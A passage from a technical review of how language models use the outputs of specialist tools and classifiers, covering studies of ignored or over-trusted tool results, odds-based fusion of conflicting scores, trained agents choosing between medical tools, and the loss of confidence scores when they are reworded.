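| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 |
| Average of all 19 | 75.0 | 19.3 | 4.8 | 0.9 |

Grok 4.3 had the best clean score, 86.33%. Skipping the tool was by far the most common failure on average. Every model except the two Llama models ignored tool results in less than 6% of tasks. Llama 3.1 8B ignored 38% of the results it received, even though it called tools on 98% of the control questions. A model that calls tools often may therefore still use their results poorly.

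Running the classifier automatically, as OCBC's application does, prevents the language model from skipping it, but the model can still ignore the result.

The instructions probably kept models from ignoring results more often. The finance prompt described the tool's output as "ground truth" and instructed models never to replace it with a remembered value, even if it surprised them. Finance still had the most ignored results, with a median of 12.2% across the 17 models other than the Llamas, compared with 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered prices and ratios compete with the tool's values. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because both medians come from the rule-based program alone, which can mistake a faithful paraphrase for an ignored result, and the three raters agreed least often on finance.

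### Setting a number aside for a verbal judgement

A model can have the right number and the right rule for acting on it, and still choose an action that breaks the rule. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, observed this in language models playing simulated Texas Hold'em poker. Before each move, the model had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. Pot odds are the amount a player must pay to stay in the hand, divided by the size of the pot after that payment. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call, which means matching the current bet.

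In one poker hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule it had just written out required a raise if its chance of winning was above 0.217, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents".

Haiku misapplied its own rule in 11.3% of decisions, and DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length, did so in 3.1%. Of the errors Wang could classify, these cases made up 33.4% for Haiku and 8.4% for DeepSeek. The rest came from poor estimates of the chance of winning or from close decisions.

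Of Haiku's misapplications, 99.5% were too cautious, and its stated chance of winning was on average 0.19 above the level that required a raise. If the problem had only been comparing decimals, Haiku would have erred in both directions. In a separate run, Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats about the hand. This cut misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Merely putting the rule in the prompt did not reliably make any of the three models tested follow it more often.

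The numbers in this experiment were the model's own estimates, not a tool's output. The rule is only a rough guide to good poker, so some of the cautious moves may have been sensible. The experiment shows that a model can act on a verbal impression instead of a number, but not that it played worse as a result. A language model that receives "pneumonia, 0.82" could make a similar mistake by dismissing the score because the patient "looks fairly well", but Wang did not test classifiers.

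### A fault classifier as the tool

*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* provides direct evidence with a classifier. Seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, diagnosed 150 simulated runs of a chemical plant, each of which was either normal or had one of five faults. The models received a numerical summary of the plant's 52 variables. They diagnosed each run first on their own, then again with the label from a specialist model, a logistic regression trained on 300 other runs.

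The language models averaged 64.7% accuracy on their own and 77.4% with the specialist's label, but the specialist alone scored 83.3%.

In 295 cases, counting each model separately, the specialist was right and the model's own diagnosis was wrong. The model's final answer was still wrong in 140 of them (47.5%). By the published counts, the final answers were wrong in 149 of the 875 cases the specialist got right (17%) and right in 87 of the 175 it got wrong (50%). The models were therefore 2.9 times as likely to correct a wrong result as to overrule a right one. To break even with the specialist, they needed to be 5 times as likely, because the specialist was right 5 times as often as it was wrong.

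The models differed greatly in how they treated the specialist's label. Without the label, Claude Opus 5.5 was as accurate as the specialist, but the two made different errors. Opus adopted the label in none of the 15 cases where only the specialist was right, and it kept its own answer in all 15 cases where only Opus was right, so the label did not improve its accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the label in 56 of the 58 cases where only the specialist was right, but it abandoned its own answer in 9 of the 12 cases where only Sonnet was right. Its final accuracy was close to the specialist's because it mostly copied the label.

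Two changes to the prompt made the models more sceptical. The first was an instruction to decide which diagnosis the evidence supported better, without automatically deferring to either source. The second added each model's own earlier diagnosis to that instruction.

| Prompt | Corrections missed (of 295) | Own correct answers lost (of 99) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's label only | 140 | 15 | 77.4% |
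| Instruction to weigh both sources | 161 | 6 | 76.1% |
| Same instruction and own earlier diagnosis | 215 | 0 | 72.2% |

When a model was shown its own earlier answer, it kept every right answer but was also more likely to keep a wrong one. Builders who ask the language model for its own diagnosis first, so that it doesn't copy the classifier's errors, should check for this effect. More reasoning didn't clearly solve the problem either. In four of the models, a higher reasoning setting raised unaided accuracy by 5.2 points but final accuracy by only 2.2, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

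The original prompt may have encouraged the models to discount the specialist. It attributed the label to "an external diagnostic advisor", described it as "not itself physical evidence", and gave no confidence score or record of past accuracy. The models therefore had no direct way of knowing that the specialist was more accurate than they were. The specialist was also chosen because it disagreed with the models often enough to give them difficult choices, so the losses may be larger than usual. The shortfall was similar with a second specialist, a random forest.

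In tests on machine bearings, the same study found no consistent pattern of too little trust. Across 22 comparisons on two bearing datasets, the layered system did clearly worse than the better of its two sources in three and clearly better in one. The other 18 were inconclusive.

### Why some studies find too much trust and others too little

The studies disagree partly because they count different errors. The planted-error tests by Yang and colleagues measure how often a model adopts a wrong result. ToolFailBench treats the tool's value as correct every time, so it can detect when a model trusts the tool too little but not when it trusts the tool too much. A model that copied every tool result would get the worst possible score in the planted-error tests but would never be counted as ignoring a result in ToolFailBench.

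Studies that measure both mistakes, following a wrong tool and overruling a correct one, still differ in their results. The small models in MemToC followed the tool at nearly the same high rate whether it was right or wrong, whereas the models reasoning over the fault classifier's output rejected almost half of the corrections they needed. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) found some large models that made both mistakes about equally often. Each model answered questions once from memory and once with tools, then settled any conflict between its two answers.

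GPT-4o chose its answer from memory in 42% of the cases where only the tool-based answer was right, and the tool-based answer in 42% of the cases where only the answer from memory was right. It therefore chose correctly in about 58% of these conflicts, but would have been right in 73% if it had always chosen the tool-based answer. The models are old, and the paper's figures are not fully consistent. For example, it reports an average conflict rate of 49.8%, but its results for the seven models average 39.9%. The comparison still shows that a model can rely on a tool too much in some cases and too little in others.

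In Cheng and colleagues' tests, answers from memory and from tools conflicted most often in maths and science, and least often in the humanities and social sciences. The conflict rate often exceeded 70% to 80% for arithmetic, compared with 30% to 40% for common-sense reasoning. When there was a conflict, accuracy was 4.5 points lower in maths and 0.5 points lower in the humanities and social sciences. These figures show where a model most often has to choose between two answers, but not which one it tends to choose in each subject.

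In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026), direct access to tools raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 10.4 points on tasks designed around tool use but lowered it by 5.0 points on difficult science questions. The researchers attribute the loss to search results replacing correct knowledge. A 32-billion-parameter model lost 6.5 points on the same questions. The scores fit the researchers' explanation but would also fit others, such as long search results distracting the model from the question.

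Whether a model adopts a wrong tool result depends partly on whether it can work out the answer itself. Yang and colleagues found that models adopted wrong search results less often for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, and wrong calculations less often for addition than for logarithms. But models often adopted wrong results even when they knew the answer. All 14 models could say unaided that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II after reading corrupted search results.

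*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* tested this more directly by changing the evidence models received about bearing faults. Models saw either a general summary of a bearing's vibrations or one that also listed the frequencies associated with each fault, and then an "engineer" suggested a wrong diagnosis. Among cases that a model had diagnosed correctly from both summaries, it changed its answer 34% of the time with the general summary and 10% with the more specific one, after an adjustment for answers that change by chance. Merely regrouping the chemical plant's measurements had no such benefit. Better evidence can therefore make a model more resistant to bad advice. It is less clear whether an easier case has the same effect, because a separate measure of how strongly the data supported the correct diagnosis did not reliably predict which answers the models gave up.

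Long reasoning may have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues found that the reasoning versions of two Qwen3 models adopted fewer wrong results than the ordinary versions. The maths models that Xu and colleagues studied also reason at length, so they may often have reached their own answer before they receive the code's output. This could plausibly explain why they tend to ignore correct results, but neither study tested that explanation.

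**Training for tool use.** Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B are almost the same size, but Llama ignored tool results more than five times as often in ToolFailBench. Soni attributes this more to model family and training than to size, though the two models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of training. The MemToC experiments isolated that effect and found that the same training examples affected different models differently. Xu and colleagues' models had all learned to use code through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This training may have taught them to doubt faulty programs, but the audit included no models without it for comparison.

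Prompt wording can affect how often models reject correct tool results. ToolFailBench's finance prompt called the tool's output "ground truth", and few models ignored it. The prompt for SimpleTIR, a family of maths models, described code results as "only auxiliary" and told the model it could choose whether to believe them. This comparison suggests that wording matters, but the studies also used different models and tasks. MemToC and the fault-classifier study provide stronger evidence because they include experiments that changed only the wording. In both, prompts that encouraged independence saved correct answers but also made models reject more correct results.

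Yang and colleagues avoided this trade-off by instructing the model to verify suspicious results, but this works only if the model has a second way to check them. With an X-ray classifier, the system's builder would have to provide one.

Yang and colleagues varied the errors they planted and showed that models adopt wrong results less often when the error is obvious. Correct results can also look wrong, such as a finding of pneumonia in a patient without a fever, so a model that rejects implausible errors might reject these too. The finance results in ToolFailBench hint at this, but Soni did not vary how surprising the correct values were, so this remains a conjecture.

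Qwen2.5 7B almost always copied the graph network's output, while the language models given the fault classifier's output missed nearly half of its corrections. The models in the fault study were more accurate on their own and had detailed measurements to reason from. Their prompt also played down the classifier's result, whereas Qwen was told to call tools for evidence. Any of these differences could explain the contrast, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show which matters most.

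## Choosing between specialists that disagree

A system such as MedRAX gives its language model several specialist models, and two of them may return different answers about the same patient. The language model then has to choose between those answers, often without a confident answer of its own. When the specialists return probabilities, there is a correct way to combine them, and the language model's choice can be judged against the result.

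### Combining two scores with odds

Suppose one classifier gives a patient a 0.8 chance of pneumonia and another gives 0.3. As odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), the scores are 4 and 0.43.

Each score combines the base rate (the share of all patients who have pneumonia) with the evidence the classifier found in this patient. Dividing the score's odds by the base-rate odds leaves the evidence alone. The result is a likelihood ratio: how many times as common this evidence is among patients with pneumonia as among those without it. Two likelihood ratios can be multiplied if both classifiers are calibrated for the same patients and their errors are independent given the true class. Independence here means that, among patients with pneumonia, a mistake by one classifier makes a mistake by the other no more likely, and the same holds among patients without it. Then

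combined odds = base-rate odds × (odds₁ / base-rate odds) × (odds₂ / base-rate odds) = odds₁ × odds₂ / base-rate odds

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) derive the same formula in *Every pooling rule has its world* and warn that multiplying the two odds without the final division counts the base rate twice.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate odds | 1 | 0.11 |
| Likelihood ratio from the 0.8 | 4 | 36 |
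| Likelihood ratio from the 0.3 | 0.43 | 3.9 |
| Combined odds | 1.7 | 15.4 |
| Combined probability | 0.63 | 0.94 |

The second classifier's 0.3 is evidence against pneumonia if the base rate is 50%, but evidence for it if the base rate is 10%, because it raises the estimated probability from 10% to 30%. In the second case, a language model that reads 0.3 as "no" wrongly treats the classifiers as disagreeing. The model can't reliably avoid this mistake unless the builder gives it the base rate.

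The right formula also depends on what the scores refer to. If the 0.8 were for the left lung and the 0.3 for the right, and the risks in the two lungs were independent, the chance of pneumonia in at least one lung would be 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. If one classifier were built for adults and the other for children, and the patient were equally likely to be either, the average, 0.55, would be correct. Tammet and colleagues point out that a test that only counts yes-or-no decisions at a threshold of 0.5 can't show which formula is right, because all these values exceed 0.5.

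### What correlated errors change

Two classifiers that read the same X-ray will often make the same mistakes, so multiplying their likelihood ratios counts some evidence twice. If the second classifier is just a copy of the first and both return 0.8 at a base rate of 50%, the combined probability is 0.94, even though the copy adds no evidence. *Residual Likelihood Forests* (2020) recommends multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them when two models are independent and the classes are equally common, but averaging them when the models are fully correlated.

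Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Suppose the two classifiers are equally good, and the logarithms of their likelihood ratios follow bell curves with correlation *r* among patients of the same class. The correct method is then to add the two logarithms and divide the sum by 1 + *r* before combining it with the base rate. For scores of 0.8 and 0.3, this gives:

| Correlation | Base rate 50% | Base rate 10% |
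|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Close to 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The assumption of independence hardly matters at a base rate of 50%, but at 10% it determines whether the result is nearly certain or borderline. A stacked model fitted on past cases can learn how much to discount the overlap, but a language model can't work this out from the two scores alone.

Counting votes loses still more information. Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, gives an example in which each source flags 90% of positive cases and 20% of negative ones, and the base rate is 20%. If two of three sources flag a case, the probability that it is positive is 39%. If two of six do, the probability is about 0.1% because the other four did not flag it, even though the number of votes in favour is the same. The calculation assumes that the sources are independent, and Wu proposes a discount for sources that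 share an origin.

### Training an agent to choose between two tools

Many medical tools return an answer in words without a usable probability, so the odds formula doesn't apply. In *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, Huai, Yang and Li (2026) trained an agent to choose between two such tools. Their system, TEA-CXA, answers multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The agent is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that can read images. The tools are MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B, two medical models of similar design.

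The agent is trained with reinforcement learning and makes several attempts at each training question. In each attempt, it calls the tools, and if they disagree, it is instructed to trust one at random. An attempt earns 1 point for a correct final answer, 0.1 for a correctly formatted tool call and 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer. Training compares each attempt's reward with the average for that question. If two attempts trust Lingshu and earn 0.2 each, and two trust MedGemma and earn 1.2 each, the average is 0.7, so the agent becomes more likely to trust MedGemma on similar questions. Over many questions, it can learn which tool to trust for which kind of image and question.

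Huai and colleagues trained the agent on two thirds of the 618 questions, tested it on the rest, and rotated the thirds so that every question was tested once. They also ran the method used in MedRAX with the same language model and tools, so a difference in tools doesn't affect the comparison. The last column covers only the questions where the tools disagreed and one was right. Its figures for each tool alone are calculated from the published accuracies.

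| Method | Accuracy (%) | Right tool chosen in conflicts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 52.4 | – |
| MedGemma alone | 66.7 | 44 |
| Lingshu alone | 70.2 | 56 |
| Untrained agent with both tools | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Both tools and Qwen's own answer | 67.6 | 46.6 |
| Same, with Qwen trained to reason | 69.7 | 54.6 |
| MedRAX method | 69.6 | 57.5 |
| TEA-CXA | 73.8 | 63.8 |

None of the methods that weren't trained to choose tools beat Lingshu alone. When the specialists disagreed, these methods did about as well as always using Lingshu's answer, or worse. Using Qwen's own answer as a third opinion lowered accuracy.

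One published example suggests why the untrained agent chose badly. Lingshu gave a wrong answer with a detailed analysis, and MedGemma gave the right answer with no analysis. The untrained agent sided with Lingshu, probably because its answer was longer, while the trained agent sided with MedGemma. Huai and colleagues don't report how often length determined the choice.

The percentages work out to 174 conflicts in which one tool was right. The trained agent chose correctly in 111 of them, 13 more than if it had always believed Lingshu. Overall, it answered 22 more questions correctly than Lingshu, so about nine of those came from outside these conflicts, presumably from questions where both tools were wrong. Choosing perfectly between the tools would have scored about 82.5%, nearly 9 points more than the agent.

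Nearly all of the trained agent's advantage came from the two smaller question sets, which contained 55 of the 174 conflicts, too few for a precise estimate. On the largest set, where the two tools were about equally accurate, the trained agent chose correctly in 67 of the 119 conflicts and the MedRAX method in 66. Unlike the untrained methods, the trained agent had also learned from labelled questions. The study didn't test a simple gate fitted on those same questions, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning was necessary.

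### Checking each claim against the image

Lou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CXRAgent*, settle conflicts without any training. Their system uses GPT-4o or Qwen-VL-Max, both general-purpose language models that can read images, to direct six chest X-ray tools. After each tool call, the directing model checks the tool's claim in four steps:

1. It restates the claim in a standard form.
2. It lists visible signs in the X-ray that support the claim.
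3. It lists signs that count against the claim, including expected signs that are missing.
4. It grades its confidence in the claim as high, medium or low.

A low grade keeps the claim out of the final reasoning and prompts the system to try another tool. In one case, MedGemma's output described an over-inflated right upper lung. The check detected neither the extra darkness nor the flattened diaphragm that would accompany over-inflation, and marked the claim as poorly supported. In difficult cases, the directing model can then simulate a team of specialists, such as a cardiologist and a lung doctor, before it answers.

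The table shows average accuracy in percent over 11 chest X-ray tasks as the researchers added each part. Only three of these tasks are question sets from the TEA-CXA test, so the averages aren't comparable with the overall results on that test.

| | Qwen-VL-Max | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 60.3 | 59.9 |
| With tools | 63.0 | 60.5 |
| With tools and checks | 65.4 | 64.3 |
| Full system with specialist team | 67.0 | 66.3 |

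The checks added 2.4 and 3.8 points. On a second set of chest X-ray questions, they added 1.4 points with either model.

The check is limited by how well the directing model reads the X-ray itself, since the same model does the checking. This weakness shows in the task of naming the angle from which an X-ray was taken. One of the tools, CheXagent, is right 97.5% of the time on its own, but the full system scored only 87.7% with Qwen and 74.0% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o did better without tools, at 79.0%. A record of each tool's past accuracy would have shown that CheXagent was the one to trust. The published results for three of the six tools allow a rough comparison. Using the best of the three for each task, chosen with hindsight, would average 65.3%, within two points of the full system.

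Lou and colleagues also created conflicts on purpose. For questions with four possible diagnoses, they presented all four as tool outputs, only one of which was correct.

| X-rays and language model | No tools | Four claims, unchecked | Four claims, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, GPT-4o | 29.7 | 25.6 | 27.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR, Qwen-VL-Max | 31.7 | 26.1 | 31.8 |
| CheXpert, GPT-4o | 49.7 | 42.0 | 46.2 |
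| CheXpert, Qwen-VL-Max | 51.4 | 43.7 | 45.6 |

Checking helped in every row, but in three of the four the model still did worse than with no tools. The four claims covered every option, so together they carried no information and the best response was to ignore them.

### Fusing the models' probabilities

A formula can also settle conflicts after the models have given their opinions. Wang (2025), in *LLM-based multi-agent system for neuro-ophthalmic diagnosis and personalized treatment planning*, combines six language models, plus an image classifier when there is an eye scan. Each model spreads a total probability of 1 over five options: three grades of diabetic eye disease (including none), glaucoma, and age-related macular degeneration. The score for each disease *d* is

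score(*d*) = sum over models of *αᵢ* × *pᵢ*(*d*) × (1 − *Hᵢ*/*H*max)

Here *pᵢ*(*d*) is the probability that model *i* assigns to disease *d*, and *αᵢ* is the model's accuracy on 20 earlier cases. *Hᵢ* is the entropy of its five probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, and *H*max is the highest possible entropy, ln 5. A model that gives each of the five diseases 20% has no influence, while one that gives a single disease 100% is weighted by its past accuracy. The program then rescales the five scores to add up to 1.

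This fusion diagnosed 78% of the test cases correctly, compared with 56% for the best single model and 44% for a simpler fusion that used only each model's ranking of the diseases. But the evidence is very weak. The "probabilities" come from the length of each language model's response, with shorter responses treated as more confident. Wang describes a test set of about 60 cases, but every reported accuracy is a multiple of 1/9, which would be very unlikely with 60 cases and suggests that there were only nine. If so, the fusion beat the best model by two cases. The study also doesn't test the accuracy and entropy terms separately.

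The formula also gives more weight to models with concentrated probabilities, so an overconfident model gets more influence than a well-calibrated one with the same past accuracy. Correcting each model's calibration before applying the formula would reduce this problem.

### Fake images: when specialists work outside their field

Language models have had their best results as referees on a task where most of the specialists don't apply to a given case. Li, Bongini and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Agentic Forensics*, ran seven detectors on every image. Each is built to detect certain kinds of manipulation, such as swapped faces, and can raise false alarms on other images.

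One study compared a fixed rule with several language models. The rule called an image fake if any detector scored above 0.5, and used average scores only to decide which kind of manipulation to report. In the main system, one language model reviewed each detector's output and discarded those that didn't apply. Another then made the decision from the image and the remaining outputs. The table shows results, in percent, on 200 images from sources that none of the detectors had trained on.

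| Method | Fakes caught | Real images cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 100 | 7 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 28 | 63.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 95 | 47 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5 as final judge | 86 | 82 | 84.0 |

The system can dismiss false alarms, as it did with a real photograph of three zebras. Four of the seven detectors called the photograph fake, one with the maximum score of 1.0. The reviewing model discarded two of the four because they were face detectors and the photograph contained no human face. GPT-5 then noted that the 1.0 score came from a detector whose highlighted areas followed the zebras' stripes, and that the remaining detector had highlighted a different zebra. It correctly judged the photograph to be real.

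With Gemma, the full system cleared 47% of real images. That share fell to 37% without a separate reviewer for each detector, and to 39% without prompts that warned about false alarms and conflicts. Replacing only the final judge with GPT-5 raised the share from 47% to 82%. GPT-5 named a detector suited to the manipulation for 72% of the fakes, compared with 74% for Gemma, so its advantage was in dismissing false alarms.

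The fixed rule was a weak baseline. If seven detectors each wrongly flagged 30% of real images, and their errors were independent, 92% of real images would be flagged by at least one detector. A stacked model fitted on labelled images would have been a fairer comparison. The study also did not test GPT-5 without the detectors, so some of its success may come from its own analysis of the images.

### Network attacks: when the detectors' error rates are known

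Fixed rules did much better in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026), where every detector applied to every case. Four detectors labelled network traffic as harmless or as an attack. Two were almost perfect on the test data, and the other two were 99.3% and 81.3% accurate.

On 300 cases where the detectors disagreed, a vote weighted by their measured error rates was right at least 99% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 37% and gave no decision on 63%, so it was nearly always right when it did decide. Prompting it to reason step by step lowered its accuracy to 23%. The comparison favours the weighted vote, because the language model was given each detector's type, training data, label and confidence, but not its error rates.

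Zhang then gave the models those error rates and an independent check that compared each case with the most similar known examples. The system sent only the difficult conflicts to the language model. The system now scored 99% with Qwen2.5 7B and 71% with Llama, while a fixed rule using the same check scored 99%.

The models' explanations suggest that they mostly counted detectors. Zhang corrupted some of the detectors' outputs, and when a model without the check adopted the false label, 95% of the explanations cited how many detectors agreed. Some models also misread the check. In an earlier version of the system, they adopted a false label 307 times even though the check pointed to the right answer each time, and 88% of their explanations cited the check as support for the false label.

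A language model helped when three of the four detectors gave the same false label. With the check, Qwen was right in 87% to 88% of these cases, compared with 80% to 83% for the fixed rule, which made no decision when the check supported neither leading candidate. But the check alone would have been right in all of them. When Zhang made the check less reliable, the system repeated its errors. The language models had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may use such evidence better.

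*Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) describes a malware detection system that starts with a vote among the known programs most similar to a suspicious one. The vote alone had an F1 score of 95.8%. Adding one language-model agent raised the score by 0.6 points, and adding five raised it by 2.6, mainly by settling close votes. A language model without the similar examples scored 79.6%.

A system doesn't have to settle every conflict. In their test of when agents should hold back, Liu and colleagues count telling the user that two tools disagree as a correct response. But reporting every disagreement would overload the recipients. Zhang estimates that a model as hesitant as Llama would send analysts about 2,400 easily resolved cases for each day of the test traffic. A builder can limit these warnings by combining the scores first and reporting a conflict only when the combined score is close to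 the decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and a base rate of 10%, scores of 0.8 and 0.3 from independent classifiers combine to 0.94 and need no warning. If the classifiers' errors are almost fully correlated, the same scores combine to 0.57, and the user should see both.

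## What happens to the confidence score

The odds formula can combine scores of 0.8 and 0.3 only while they are still numbers. A layered system can lose the number if the language model never reads it, turns it into a phrase such as "high risk", or replaces it with its own confidence estimate. The final label can still be right in all three cases, so a test that counts only right answers will miss the loss. The loss matters to anyone who uses the result later, such as a hospital that wants to prioritize the patients most likely to have pneumonia, or to raise its threshold when it has too few beds.

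### Scores that have little or no effect

The simplest way to lose a confidence score is to leave it out of the prompt, as the *EviAgent* system does when it gives its language model only a list of diseases. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general fault of systems built from several components. Each component passes on its decision without the uncertainty behind it, so a near-tie and a confident choice can look the same to the next component. In the paper's small experiments, adding an uncertainty signal to the output made the next model less overconfident, for every model tested. The uncertainty in those experiments came from a language model, whereas a classifier's uncertainty is easier to pass on because it is already a number.

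A language model can also make little use of a number available to it. Wang and Vemuri's agent rarely checked the anomaly score, and numerical reliability labels had little effect in Yang and colleagues' search test.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured whether a language model changes its decisions by the right amount when told how accurate an adviser is. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers then told it that another language model had chosen the other latitude, and gave that adviser's accuracy as 50%, 60%, 70% or a higher figure. The adviser was fictional, so they could set its accuracy freely. They calculated Gemma's confidence in its first answer from the probabilities it gave to the two options.

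By Bayes' rule, Gemma should switch only when its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy, provided the two models' errors are unrelated. An adviser that is right 50% of the time on a two-way question is no better than a coin toss, and the prompt included this fact. The table compares the ideal switching point with the confidence below which Gemma switched more often than not.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal switching point | Gemma's switching point |
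|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma's confidence moved in the right direction in response to the number, but much too far when the adviser disagreed. It moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule required in those cases, compared with 1.1 times when the adviser agreed.

In these runs, the prompt hid Gemma's first answer. When the prompt showed it, Gemma changed its answer in 39% of disagreements, compared with 85% when it was hidden. The same score can therefore have a very different effect depending on the rest of the prompt. GPT-4o showed similar tendencies, but all the models in the study are now old. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) also found that language models chose an option more often, and with more confidence, as its probability rose, though the strength of the effect varied between tasks.

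Newer models seem better at acting on a probability. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* with decisions such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease. They worded each decision rule in three equivalent ways. For example, they told the model to act if the probability was above 10%, said that a missed case was nine times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won nine points or lost one. They then estimated the threshold each model used from its answers over hundreds of cases. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the instructed thresholds in all three versions. Weaker models were further off and used different thresholds depending on the wording, often needing a higher probability to act when the rule was described as a bet.

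The models in this study estimated the probabilities themselves. A model that applies a threshold correctly to its own estimate will probably apply it correctly to a classifier's score, but the study doesn't test that.

### Scores that become words

Suppose a classifier gives scores of 0.97 and 0.93 to two patients with pneumonia, and 0.88 and 0.82 to two patients without it. Each patient with pneumonia scores higher than each without, so the AUROC is 1.0. The language model then writes "high risk" for all four.

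*B-CARE* (2026) gives the formula for AUROC when some cases tie:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

The four patients make four pairs of one sick and one healthy person. Before the rewording, all four pairs were in the right order. Afterwards all four are ties, so the AUROC is (0 + ½ × 4)/4 = 0.5, the same as chance.

No later threshold can undo this. With the original scores, a hospital could set a threshold of 0.90 and flag both sick patients and neither healthy one. If it has only the words, it can flag all four patients or none.

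Using more risk words helps only if the boundaries between them fall in the right places. If the language model wrote "very high risk" for scores of 0.90 and above, it would happen to separate these four patients perfectly. But if the healthy patient with 0.88 had scored 0.91, that patient would get the same label as both sick patients, and the AUROC would be 0.75 even though the scores still ranked everyone correctly.

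Coarse scales cause the same problem in practice. The *B-CARE* method has a language model rate the evidence for each possible label from 0 to 3, then uses the ratings to estimate which of a model's labels are likely to be wrong. The final score is the difference between two of these ratings, so it has only seven possible values. On COVID texts, about half the cases shared the lowest value. The method's AUROC was about 0.095 lower than that of a score taken directly from a model's probabilities.

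### How language models translate between numbers and words

A person or model reading a word may also take it to mean a different number than the writer intended. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 language models to give a probability for each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and compared the answers with pooled results from 20 older studies of people.

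The models ordered the expressions as people do, and agreed with them closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most of the others, the models gave higher numbers than people did. "Possible" meant about 51% to the models and 37% to people, though people disagree widely about that word. A doctor who reads "pneumonia is unlikely" may therefore take the risk to be lower than the language model meant. Asking the models to explain their answers usually made each model more consistent, but it didn't remove the difference between models and people.

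Petridis and colleagues also tested how well a model converts numbers to words and back. They gave a model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word, then asked in a separate query what number that word represented. The error is the absolute difference between the two numbers. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25 points.

| Model | Average round-trip error (points) | Different numbers returned |
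|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 | 12 |

Even the best model's error is about as large as the five-point gap between the lowest-scoring sick patient and the highest-scoring healthy one in the example. Four of the 19 models, all small, did worse than the constant answer. Builders often use small models for a system's intermediate steps to save money, and in those steps one component uses another's wording as evidence.

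Context can further distort how a model interprets a word. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models gave the same expression a higher probability when they already judged the statement it described to be true. A model that already favors a diagnosis of pneumonia could therefore treat "likely pneumonia" as stronger evidence than another model would, counting its initial judgment twice.

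A fixed table can make the translation from score to words more consistent. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) assigns a phrase to each range of confidence, based on a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 common expressions. An application could do the same with a classifier's score, so that 0.82 always produced the same phrase. Patients with different scores in the same range would still get the same phrase, so the application would also have to keep the number to rank them.

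### Scores that the language model replaces with its own

Many systems ask the language model how confident it is in its final answer and save that number instead of the classifier's score. The new number can be better if the language model has read useful notes. It can also be worse. In the credit-default study, the language model saw the random forest's probability and still ranked clients slightly less well than the forest did.

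There are two common ways to get a confidence score from a language model. A stated confidence is a number the model writes, such as "90% sure". A token-based confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer, such as "yes" rather than "no", as it writes it. The two draw on partly different information. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a Gemma model's internal activations just after its answer explained 38% of the variation in its stated confidence beyond what token probabilities explained.

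The main weakness of stated confidence is that models use very few different numbers. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) studied 25 combinations of a language model and a set of yes-or-no questions. It converted each stated confidence to a probability of "yes", so 95% confidence in "no" became a 5% probability of "yes". These probabilities ranked cases surprisingly well. But a typical model used only six levels of confidence, and 58% of cases shared a single level. GPT-4o mini used only two levels on one of the question sets. A hospital that wanted to handle the 70% most confident cases automatically could not, because no threshold would select 70%.

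Asking for three decimal places in the confidence score added only noise, and ranking got worse in all six tests. In one, GPT-4o mini's ranking score fell from 0.936 to 0.580, which is lower than a random order would get.

Asking each question in ten different ways and combining the answers with a fitted formula produced more levels. In the version with ten sub-questions, the median number of levels rose to 228 and the largest tie shrank to 3% of cases. But this method takes ten times as many queries, and it ranked cases better than a single stated confidence in only 4 of the 25 combinations. It mostly helped weak models and sometimes harmed strong ones.

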